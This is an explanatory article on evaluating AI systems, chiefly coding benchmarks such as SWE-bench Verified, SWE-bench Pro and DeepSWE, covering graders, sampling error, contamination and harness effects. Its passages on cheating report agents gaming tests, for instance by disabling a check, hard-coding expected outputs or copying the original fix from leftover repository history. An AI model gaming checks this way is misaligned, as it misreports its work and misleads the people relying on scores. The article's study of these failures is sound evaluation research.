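# How AI Systems Are Evaluated on Software Engineering, Interaction with People, and AI Research and Development

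## What an evaluation consists of and what a score can show

An evaluation of an AI system is a test in which someone gives the system a task and judges the result by a rule fixed in advance. Companies publish evaluation results when they release a new model, customers use them to choose between products, and government institutes use them to judge whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack. Most of these results are scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, so that people can compare systems.

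Older benchmarks for language models consisted mostly of questions with short answers. Many of the systems tested today are agents, AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a command line, and testing them requires a much more elaborate setup. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were only beginning to emerge.

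### One task from instruction to verdict

A benchmark task might involve a small program that splits restaurant bills. According to the instruction, when three people share a $10.00 bill, the program's shares add up to $9.99. The agent is asked to fix the program so that the shares always add up to the bill and no two differ by more than a cent.

The environment is where the agent works, in this case an isolated virtual computer with the program's files, the Python language and a few tests the program's developers had already written. The harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives the model tools, prompts and limits. It passes on the instruction, runs each command the model issues, returns the output, and ends the attempt when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit, such as fifty commands. The agent opens the file, finds the line that rounds every share down, and changes it so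 that leftover cents go one each to the first people on the list. It runs the existing tests, sees that they pass, and submits its work.

The grader decides whether an attempt succeeded. In this task, it is a set of tests that are hidden from the agent and run on its finished work. One test splits $10.00 three ways and checks that the shares add up to 1,000 cents. Another checks that the program can still split $9.00 three ways, as it could before the repair. Both pass, so the verdict is 1; if either had failed, it would have been 0. The benchmark score is the average verdict over all the tasks.

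That score measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. A higher command limit or a better editing tool can raise the same model's score.

### Graders for code, conversation and research

Hidden tests suit software because the grader can run the code and see what happens. They cover only behaviour that someone thought to test, and a repair can pass them while leaving the code hard for the next developer to work with. Some coding benchmarks therefore add a rubric, a list of criteria that a second AI model or a person applies to the work.

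One way to evaluate an AI system that works with people is to check the end state. If an airline's AI agent says it has booked a flight, the grader checks the reservation database for the booking. Hiring thousands of customers is impractical, so the agent often talks to a simulated user, a second language model given a customer's story and wishes. Checking the database doesn't show whether the agent was clear or patient. Evaluators can ask people to rate the answers, but ratings measure what people like, which may not be what helps them. In a trial, some people work with the AI system and others without it, preferably assigned at random, and researchers compare how the two groups do. Trials are slow and expensive, but some questions can't be answered any other way.

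AI research tasks often have no single right answer. If the goal is to improve a number, such as a program's running time or a newly trained model's error, the grader can use a continuous score that gives partial credit for partial improvement. Graders use rubrics for papers and analyses, and experts may disagree about whether the criteria are met. A human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks, helps readers interpret these scores. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, measures the length of tasks by how long they take people. It reports a "time horizon", the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete half the time.

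### Wrong verdicts

Suppose the hidden test for the bill program had accepted only the shares 334, 333 and 333, in that order. An agent that gave the leftover cent to the last person would have failed despite following the instruction. This is a false negative, a correct solution that the grader rejects. The tests described above allow the opposite mistake, a false positive, in which the grader accepts an incorrect solution. An agent might give all the leftover cents to the first person, which works for $10.00, where one cent is left over, but not for $10.01, where two are. No test covers $10.01, so the faulty repair passes.

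False negatives can greatly lower a score. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher at the company found several faults, including that the grader rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…. The score was 95% after repairs, but Anthropic had also switched to a less restrictive harness, so fixing the grader does not explain the whole increase.

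Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for such faults. The agent reported a major fault in 25.7% of all the tasks and in 14.1% of the coding tasks. Sometimes the instruction left out something that the grader required, sometimes the environment lacked a program that the instruction called for, and sometimes the grader itself was wrong. These percentages are rough, because only 41 to 58% of the agent's findings in three benchmarks exactly matched an entry in lists of known faults. The lists were incomplete, so some of the other findings may also be real faults.

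A score can also mislead when the grader works as designed. One cause is contamination, which is a model's exposure during training to the tasks or solutions it is tested on. If the bill program were a public project whose developers had fixed the bug years ago, a model might remember their fix, and its score would be little evidence of how well it handles a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

Reward hacking, or cheating, means getting a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task as intended. The agent in the example could add a line that returns 334, 333 and 333 whenever three people split a $10.00 bill. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, distinguishes gaming the grader in this way from looking up the answer during the test, for instance by downloading a later version of the program that already has the bug fixed. In one case from CAISI's records, OpenAI's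 o4-mini had to repair a program in which a built-in check was failing, and it passed the tests by disabling the check.

Estimates of how often agents cheat depend heavily on the opportunities a benchmark gives them. Hamin and Edelman estimated that at least 0.2% of attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes from GitHub, succeeded by disabling checks. On an internal cybersecurity benchmark with several loopholes, at least 4.8% of attempts succeeded by cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) deliberately planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classed 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking. A prompt that stressed valid work lowered that rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

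Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tried to measure reward hacking without judging intent. Their agents could see tests of single features, while hidden tests combined the same features. The researchers used the difference between the two pass rates as their measure of hacking. In one clear case of hacking, an agent's "compiler", a program that should translate any code given to it, was a 2,900-line table of remembered test inputs. The pass-rate gap is harder to interpret, because an agent that tries honestly but builds a poor program will also pass the single-feature tests and fail the combined ones. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits incompetence about as well as it fits cheating.

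### Sampling error

Even a benchmark without any of these faults gives an uncertain score. Its tasks are a sample of those its makers might have chosen, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the standard formula for pass-or-fail results, in which p is the share of tasks solved and n the number of tasks:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

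If a model solves 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, about 3.5 points here, so it runs from 76.5 to 83.5%. For a score of 50% on 7 tasks, the standard error is about 19 points and the interval runs from roughly 13 to 87%. The formula is only approximate for so few tasks, but a more exact calculation would also give a very wide interval.

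The difference between two models' scores includes the uncertainty in both. If each model scores about 80% on 500 separately drawn tasks, the difference has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a four-point lead could be due to chance. When both models attempt the same tasks, an analyst can reduce this error by comparing their results task by task. If those results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.8 points.

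All of this assumes that the tasks are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the 500 tasks come from 50 programs, ten from each. A model will tend to get similar results on all ten tasks from a program, because they all depend on how well it understands that program. In the extreme case, where a model always passes or fails all ten tasks together, the benchmark has only 50 independent pieces of evidence. The standard error is then 5.7 points instead of 1.8, and the interval is about 11 points each way. Real benchmarks lie in between. Miller found the largest effect in a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error.

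Running each task several times averages out a different source of noise, the variation in what a model does from one attempt to the next. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for this kind of analysis, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Repeated runs do not reduce the noise from the choice of tasks, since ten attempts at one task do not count as ten tasks. They also do not correct a grader that rejects right answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16% gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

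Sampling error also matters when judging saturation, the state in which the best systems score so high that a test no longer separates them or bounds their ability. If the five best agents all score between 97 and 99%, the benchmark can't rank them or show how much harder a task they could manage. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly saturated by comparing the gap between the first and fifth models with its standard error. The paper's formula uses the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself, which makes the standard error larger. On a 500-task benchmark with scores around 80%, a gap of seven points would count as high saturation, although it is nearly three standard errors wide by the ordinary formula. When the researchers used the full number of tasks, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one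 of five saturation bands, though the order of the benchmarks changed little. Saturation on a good test may mean that the models have mastered the task.

### From a score to a claim

A test's quality depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues describe how evaluators turn an abstract ability into tasks, the tasks into a score, and the score into a claim about the ability. Any of these steps can fail. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) examined coding benchmarks that developers used for the leading models of October 2026. Of the eight whose scoring they could analyse, seven reported the share of tasks passed, often as a measure of something as broad as software engineering capability. A high pass rate is decent evidence that an agent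 can implement a described change, but much weaker evidence that it can work out what a customer needs, design a large system, or review a colleague's code.

One way to check a benchmark's validity is to see which other tests rank models similarly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was more similar to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. A developer who cites a good BBQ accuracy score as evidence of low bias may mostly be showing that its model reasons well.

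How much validity a score needs depends on the claim it is used to support. A capability claim is that a system can do X. If the bill-splitting agent correctly repairs new faults under stated conditions, it can repair such faults, and the score shows roughly how reliably. A usefulness claim is that the system helps people do X, so the test has to include people. An agent that repairs 80% of faults could still slow its users down if finding the bad repairs takes longer than writing good ones. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues more generally that even a well-supported capability claim is not enough to show that a benchmark result will hold in practice.

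A risk claim states that a system could, or could not, cause some harm. To show that it could, evaluators need evidence of the dangerous ability and a plausible route from that ability to the harm. Showing that it could not is much harder. If the claim rests on lack of ability, it must hold for the most the system can do in anyone's hands, but a failed attempt in a test shows only that the system did not succeed that time with that harness. For example, if a model fails all of 20 independent hacking tasks, its true success rate could still be up to 14% at the 95% confidence level, even with perfect graders.

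Flaws that understate ability therefore matter more for a claim of safety than flaws that overstate it. False negatives, a broken environment or a tight limit on steps can make a dangerous model look harmless, and a developer who trusts the score may release it without safeguards. Contamination and false positives tend to cause needless caution, which wastes money and time but is usually easier to correct. A company choosing a coding assistant has more reason to worry about overstatement, because an inflated score may lead it to buy a product that doesn't work. The errors in two widely used benchmarks seem, on balance, to understate ability. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks they considered faulty, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of work at the command line.

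The main defence against understatement is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and budget. An evaluator might let the agent in the bill example run Python, tell it to plan before editing, or take the best of several attempts. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed models 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Several benchmark scores kept rising well past the usual limits, and newer models generally scored higher at the large budgets, so a test that keeps its old limit may understate each new generation by more.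 In some of these runs, the models were told after every submission whether it was correct. An attacker may get that kind of feedback, since a break-in either works or doesn't, but someone working on an open research problem usually doesn't get it.

When a test measures conduct instead of ability, the dangerous error is a score that is too high rather than too low. For example, if a test measures how often a model refuses to write malware, a grader that wrongly counts harmful answers as refusals makes the model look safer than it is.

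## SWE-bench Verified and the bug fixes taken from GitHub

SWE-bench is a benchmark of real software repairs from public projects on GitHub, a website where developers store code and discuss changes to it. Like the bill-splitting task, each task has an instruction, an environment and hidden tests. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 of these tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. It became the standard coding benchmark in announcements of new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to stop too, after finding that many of the tests rejected correct work and that some of the solutions were in the training data of leading models.

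### From a GitHub issue to a task

Someone who finds a bug in a public program, or wants a new feature, can post a report called an issue. A developer who addresses it submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's repository and often includes new tests. A maintainer then accepts (merges) or rejects the pull request. A merged pull request and its issue therefore supply most of what a benchmark task needs: a description of the problem, a working solution, and a way to check other solutions.

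*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. The researchers kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. For each one, they took the repository as it stood before the change, added only the new tests, and ran them. Then they applied the rest of the change, known as the gold patch, and ran the tests again. They kept the pull request only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second. They also dropped any that would not install or run, which left 2,294 tasks.

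The agent gets the issue text and the old repository. The hidden tests are the fail-to-pass tests, which check that the problem is gone, and regression tests, which passed before the fix and must still pass. The median task has 51 regression tests. As with the bill program, the agent's work has to pass every test.

One task comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed when given the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test calls the function with that expression and checks the result, so any correct fix should pass. Another task concerns Sphinx, a program that produces documentation. Sphinx formatted one section of a page wrongly when a certain setting was on. A model that Jimenez and colleagues trained found the right function but rewrote it to behave as if the setting were always on, so its fix failed a test that turned the setting off.

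On average, the gold patch changes 33 lines in a repository of 438,000 lines. The models of 2023 couldn't take in that much code, and Jimenez and colleagues did not let them browse it. Instead, a search program picked out files that seemed relevant, and the model wrote its patch in a single attempt. At one of the length limits they tried, almost half of the searches found none of the files that the gold patch edited. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks using the search results and 4.8% when the researchers gave it the right files, so the first scores reflected the search program as well as the model.

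### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

This procedure guarantees that the gold patch passes the tests, but not that a different correct patch would pass or that the issue contains enough information to write a correct patch. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` option. The developers decided after discussion to retire the option, and the hidden test checks for a warning with the exact wording they chose, including two version numbers. An agent fails if it makes the option work or if it retires the option with a differently worded warning.

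OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. The company used SWE-bench in its safety framework and worried that the benchmark understated what its models could do. It hired 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any one reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either question.

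The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and a few other faults, which left about 540. It kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new selection. To check whether the new selection was simply easier, OpenAI compared tasks with similar estimated repair times. Scores were higher within those groups too, most clearly among the shorter tasks, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks of every length. But the review also removed vague requests that a developer might have clarified by asking a question, which is a normal part of the job.

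The remaining tasks cover a fairly narrow range of software engineering. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) point out that nearly half of the tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites, and that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Only 45 of the 500 tasks had an estimated repair time of more than an hour. These estimates may be too low. When METR timed engineers on four tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But four tasks is a very small sample, and it isn't clear how well the engineers knew the code.

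### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best published score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to faults in the tasks, and reported the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and picked out 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault that any of them reported.

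They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required some detail of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for features not mentioned in the issue. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The tests for the task pylint-4551 are too narrow. Pylint is a program that checks Python code, and it includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user asked for the diagrams to show type hints, the notes in Python code that say what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who added this wrote a new function, `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import that function by name, but the issue doesn't mention it. If an agent makes the diagrams show exactly what the user asked for but gives its function another name, the test file stops with an import error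 before any test checks a diagram.

The tests for sympy-18199 are too wide. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p. According to the issue, it misses a solution when a is a multiple of p. For example, if a is 289 (17 × 17), n is 5 and p is 17, the function doesn't return x = 0, even though 0 and 289 both leave no remainder. The repair is short, but the original pull request dealt with three issues at once and, among other things, extended the function to values of p that are not prime. The task includes the text of only one issue but the tests for all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

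OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. It had selected the 138 because o3 had trouble with them, and faulty tasks are bound to be more common in such a group. OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests must accept at least one solution, but some may still reject other correct ones. The 16% therefore counts only the known faulty tasks and is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems could solve and judged 14 of the 40 invalid.

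The slowdown might have had little to do with the models. If no model could pass the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, less than three points above the record of 80.9%. That limit was not strict, however, because the engineers classed the tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and some models were passing them.

The faults described so far all lower scores, but the grader can also raise them by accepting faulty patches. Brand and Denain note that it runs only the test files that the original pull request touched, so a patch can pass while breaking something elsewhere in the project. METR (2026) also asked some maintainers about passing patches and found that they would not merge many of them.

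### What the models remembered

GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One was a Django task whose tests require a new option named `edit_only`, which the issue does not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model noted that the option had perhaps been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. It had evidently learned this from Django's release notes or something similar, and so it knew to add the option.

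OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description, gold patch and tests of each task, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get task-specific information out of a model, and could change its approach as it went. One judge model rated how much the questioned model revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions, and OpenAI's staff read the examples that were published.

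The most convincing example is from Gemini. Given only the task's ID, it reproduced a Django fix that stops usernames from ending in a line break, including the old and new code and the correct line numbers. It is hard to see how it could have done this without having seen the fix.

The other two published examples are weaker evidence than OpenAI claims. GPT-5.2 received part of an issue about a needless database query when a username is missing. It named the right function and wrote the new condition exactly, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the model put the condition a few lines too early. The function would stop before looking for a username stored under another field name, such as an e-mail address, so some valid logins would fail. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an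 astronomy library, word for word. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in the repository before the fix and any agent attempting the task could read them. Quoting them shows mainly that the model had trained on Astropy's old code.

The evidence shows that some leading models had seen material about some of the tasks, including at least one complete solution. The probe could not show how many points this added to any model's score. OpenAI did not say for how many of the 500 tasks it found strong contamination. A model that can recall a fix under questioning also does not necessarily need it, since many of these repairs are easy enough to work out. The 31 surprising successes amount to 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score, but some of them may have been good guesses, and memory may also have helped with tasks that nobody found suspicious. OpenAI reported that models were more likely to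 succeed on problems they had seen, but did not give the size of the effect.

Contamination can also help a model pass faulty tests. A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` can pass a test that would unfairly reject a model that doesn't. Even if the first model is capable enough to deserve credit for the task, it gets that credit for remembering the name. A benchmark with both problems can therefore rank a model that has memorized more above one that is better at programming.

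Anthropic tried to estimate the effect on its own models in April 2026, in the system card (the technical report published with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points more than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. An AI auditor compared each patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the model had remembered it, ignoring similarities that any competent solution would have. Anthropic then removed every task on which any of the compared models seemed to have remembered the patch, and recalculated the scores. At a setting that removed 8 to 15% of the tasks in each of three related benchmarks, the new model's lead shrank by at most 3.5 points.

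Most of the lead remained, which is decent evidence against OpenAI's strongest claim, that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real ability. There were still signs that Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder tasks, because it did about as well on the suspicious ones as on the rest, while the older models did worse on them. The method also detects memorisation only when a model's code visibly resembles the original fix. It would miss a model that had memorised which function to change, or what the hidden tests check, and then wrote the code in its own way. It is also better at explaining the gap between two models than at measuring how much contamination has raised both their scores.

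In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues had found little sign of a problem. Given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.9% of the tasks from before 2023 and 4.2% of the later ones. They expected to keep adding new issues so that models could be tested on tasks newer than their training data. But the 500 tasks in Verified stayed the same while each new generation of models trained on more recent copies of the internet.

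### How the harness changes the score

Two people who run the same model on SWE-bench Verified can get quite different results. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an unusually full account of how the research group runs the benchmark. The group uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its computers. The agent can issue commands and edit files. It has a budget of two million tokens of new input and output, and after each step it gets a reminder of how much is left. Agents rarely reach the limit unless they get stuck in a loop.

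Some of the choices are meant to prevent cheating. The agent has no network access, so it can't look up the fix online. Epoch AI also deletes everything in the repository's history that came after the issue, because that later history includes the human solution. This is easy to get wrong. The SWE-bench team believed its own environments hid this history, but had to patch them after finding that they did not.

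Another instruction, not to modify the tests, is meant to avoid false negatives rather than to prevent cheating. The grader uses the project's original tests whatever the agent does to its own copy, so an agent that renamed a function to tidy the code and updated the tests to match would fail even though its work was sensible.

In February 2026 Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its harness, environments and token limits. Scores rose significantly even though the models had not changed, so comparing a score from January with one from March would overstate progress in AI. Epoch AI reran the most important models to allow fair comparisons. The missing 16 tasks affect scores much less. When Epoch AI removed them from another group's results for GPT-5 Mini, the score fell from 59.9% to 59.8%.

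The harness greatly affected the scores of early models. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a smaller selection of SWE-bench tasks with a simple search program like that of 2023, and 28.3% with a more elaborate agent harness. The effect has since shrunk but not disappeared. In a later comparison on SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching only the harness changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model.

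To compare models on equal terms, the SWE-bench team runs them all in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that provides little more than a command line. The resulting scores can differ considerably from companies' own figures. The record of 80.9% at the time of OpenAI's audit was Anthropic's own result for Claude Opus 4.5, but the model got 76.8% in the SWE-bench team's run that same month (Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). That four-point difference is larger than the gap between the record and the supposed limit of 83.6%.

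A model can score lower in a more elaborate harness. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard from a company that tests models, lists GPT-5.5 at 82.6% in the minimal harness and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. Codex took under two minutes on the average task, compared with seven for the minimal harness, and cost half as much, so it may have done less work. The Codex score is the relevant one for a buyer.

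### Where the benchmark stands

In April 2026, a co-creator of SWE-bench, posting on Hacker News as ofirpress, said that SWE-bench Verified was saturated at Mythos Preview's score of 93.9%. On Vals AI's final leaderboard, from September, Claude Opus 5 leads with 97.0%, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. First and third place differ by four tasks, which is well within sampling error. GLM 5.3 Flash, a small model, scores 92.0% at a cost of about two cents a task. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

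These scores are far above 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 failed 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers found faulty, assuming the tests had not changed since the audit. Perhaps it remembered the fixes, or guessed from the style of the surrounding code what the original developers would have done. Some of the tasks may also have been less unfair than the engineers thought. Finding out would require going through the 82 one by one, and Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that outsiders can't do this because OpenAI never published the audit's verdicts on individual tasks. In 2024, by contrast, it published all of its reviewers' ratings. With the audit's verdicts, anyone could calculate a model's score on the 418 tasks that the audit did not fault.

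Brand and Denain wrote in 2025 that saturation of SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories on their own. That seems right for well-known public projects, since even a model that had memorised a fair number of the answers would need real skill to pass 485 tasks. A very high score is much weaker evidence about a company's private code, which the model has never seen and whose problems nobody has described as clearly. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too.

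## SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, the proposed replacements

The company Scale AI published SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software changes, in September 2025. OpenAI stopped recommending it after estimating that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Datacurve, a small company, published DeepSWE in May 2026. People wrote its 113 tasks and their grading tests from scratch, rather than using old GitHub changes.

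### What Scale AI changed

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, noted that 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need a change of only one or two lines. They left out very small changes, and the average gold patch in their benchmark has 107 lines across about four files. The 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. No repository supplies more than 100 tasks, so familiarity with one project can raise a model's score only slightly, whereas familiarity with Django could raise it more in Verified.

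The benchmark has three parts, which differ in how they guard against contamination. The 731 public tasks come from 11 projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to release it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected developers of commercial models to keep such code out of their training data for legal reasons. This works only if developers filter by licence, because anyone can download the code. Scale AI is keeping another 858 tasks, from 12 similar projects, private so that it can later check whether models have become better at the public tasks than at unseen ones. The remaining 276 tasks come from private code that Scale AI bought from start-ups.

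In the first results, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks but only 15.7% of those from start-ups. This could be a sign of contamination, but the start-ups' code may also be harder to work with. The budget matters too, since GPT-5 solved only 25.9% of the public tasks with a spending limit of $2 per task, which is much closer to its score on the start-ups' tasks.

Scale AI also tried to avoid the kind of unfair tests found in Verified. Besides a description of the problem, the agent gets a list of requirements and, where needed, the names of the functions and classes that the hidden tests use. In one task, the agent has to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, look up missing details in Google Books. The requirements state that a function called `stage_from_google_books`, in a specified file, must do the lookup, and that the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google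 returns more than one match. These details keep the agent from failing because it chose a different function name, but they also leave it much less to design.

Deng and colleagues measured how much the extra text helps. Without it, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternative solutions. But the requirements also tell the agent what to build, so some of the drop may be a real loss of ability. The comparison can't separate the two effects.

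### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting point was probably too low, so part of the rise seems to come from a larger budget. Deng and colleagues report the same 23.3% for GPT-5 at medium effort with the $2 limit. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% with that limit and 41.8% in their main results, apparently without it.

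OpenAI's audit began with an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents explored each repository, ran tests and looked into common failures, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task, formed a view before seeing the filter's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

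The faults fell into four categories. Two of them, overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, correspond to the narrow and broad tests that OpenAI found in Verified. The other two are low-coverage tests, which check too little and so let incomplete work pass, and misleading prompts, which point the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low coverage. The engineers picked it as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents picked it in 4.1%.

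If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks, or 66%, were sound, yet the best model passed about 587, so it must have passed at least 105 or so broken ones. Low-coverage tests make a task easier to pass, and a model can pass an overly strict test by guessing or remembering the original code, as some did with Verified. A model can therefore score higher than the share of sound tasks, and subtracting the broken tasks from its score does not give its true ability.

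OpenAI did not further review the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so its 30% estimate effectively treats them all as sound. Tasks with low-coverage tests are especially likely to be among them, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and tests that let incomplete work pass produce few failures.

An independent audit had already suggested the same. The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, a programmer posted a check of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common fault was lenient tests. One task asks for a way to register on a forum with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. Another task's tests came from a version of the program with a bug, and they require the check "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" to be false, so a correct implementation fails. The sample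 was small and the analysis relied on a model's judgement, but the tasks were chosen at random, so the result did not depend on a filter.

Many environments also still contained the repository's later history, as SWE-bench's did before its repair, and some agents copied the original solution from that history. Datacurve's review flagged over 12% of attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 for this, and none by OpenAI's models, according to *When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters* (2026). Such attempts made up about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's. Some developers altered the official environment before testing to prevent such copying, including those of the Chinese scientific model described in *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), so published scores on SWE-bench Pro do not all measure the same thing.

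### DeepSWE

To avoid contamination, Datacurve paid contributors, many of them maintainers of the projects involved, to write 113 new tasks for 91 repositories in five languages. Because the tasks were new and their solutions are never added to the projects, at launch a model could not have trained on the solutions, and there was no original fix to look up.

DeepSWE's tasks are larger than SWE-bench Pro's, but their prompts are shorter. By Datacurve's count, the average reference solution has 668 lines, compared with 120 in SWE-bench Pro, and the average prompt has 2,158 characters, compared with 4,614. The prompt describes the desired behaviour, and the agent has to find the right files and choose a design.

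DeepSWE's hidden tests run the program and check only its behaviour. In SWE-bench Pro, the tests for one task call a helper function, `parseRpmQfLine`, that the prompt never mentions. The pylint task in SWE-bench Verified has the same fault.

GPT-5.5 led DeepSWE at launch with 70%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 54%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro, scored 0%. With 113 tasks, the standard error of a 70% score is about 4.3 points, so GPT-5.5's lead is probably real, but the 2-point gap between the next two models is too small to rank them. Epoch AI notes that each configuration attempts the full set four times, but repeated attempts do not make up for the small number of tasks.

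*DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), a talk by one of Datacurve's engineers, reports that SWE-bench Pro's standard prompt discouraged agents from testing their own work by telling them that the tests were taken care of. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote new tests in over 80% of their attempts at DeepSWE, which has no such instruction, but in only 3 to 28% of their attempts at SWE-bench Pro. The instruction may therefore have lowered SWE-bench Pro scores, which people read as a measure of skill.

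#### Datacurve's audit of SWE-bench Pro

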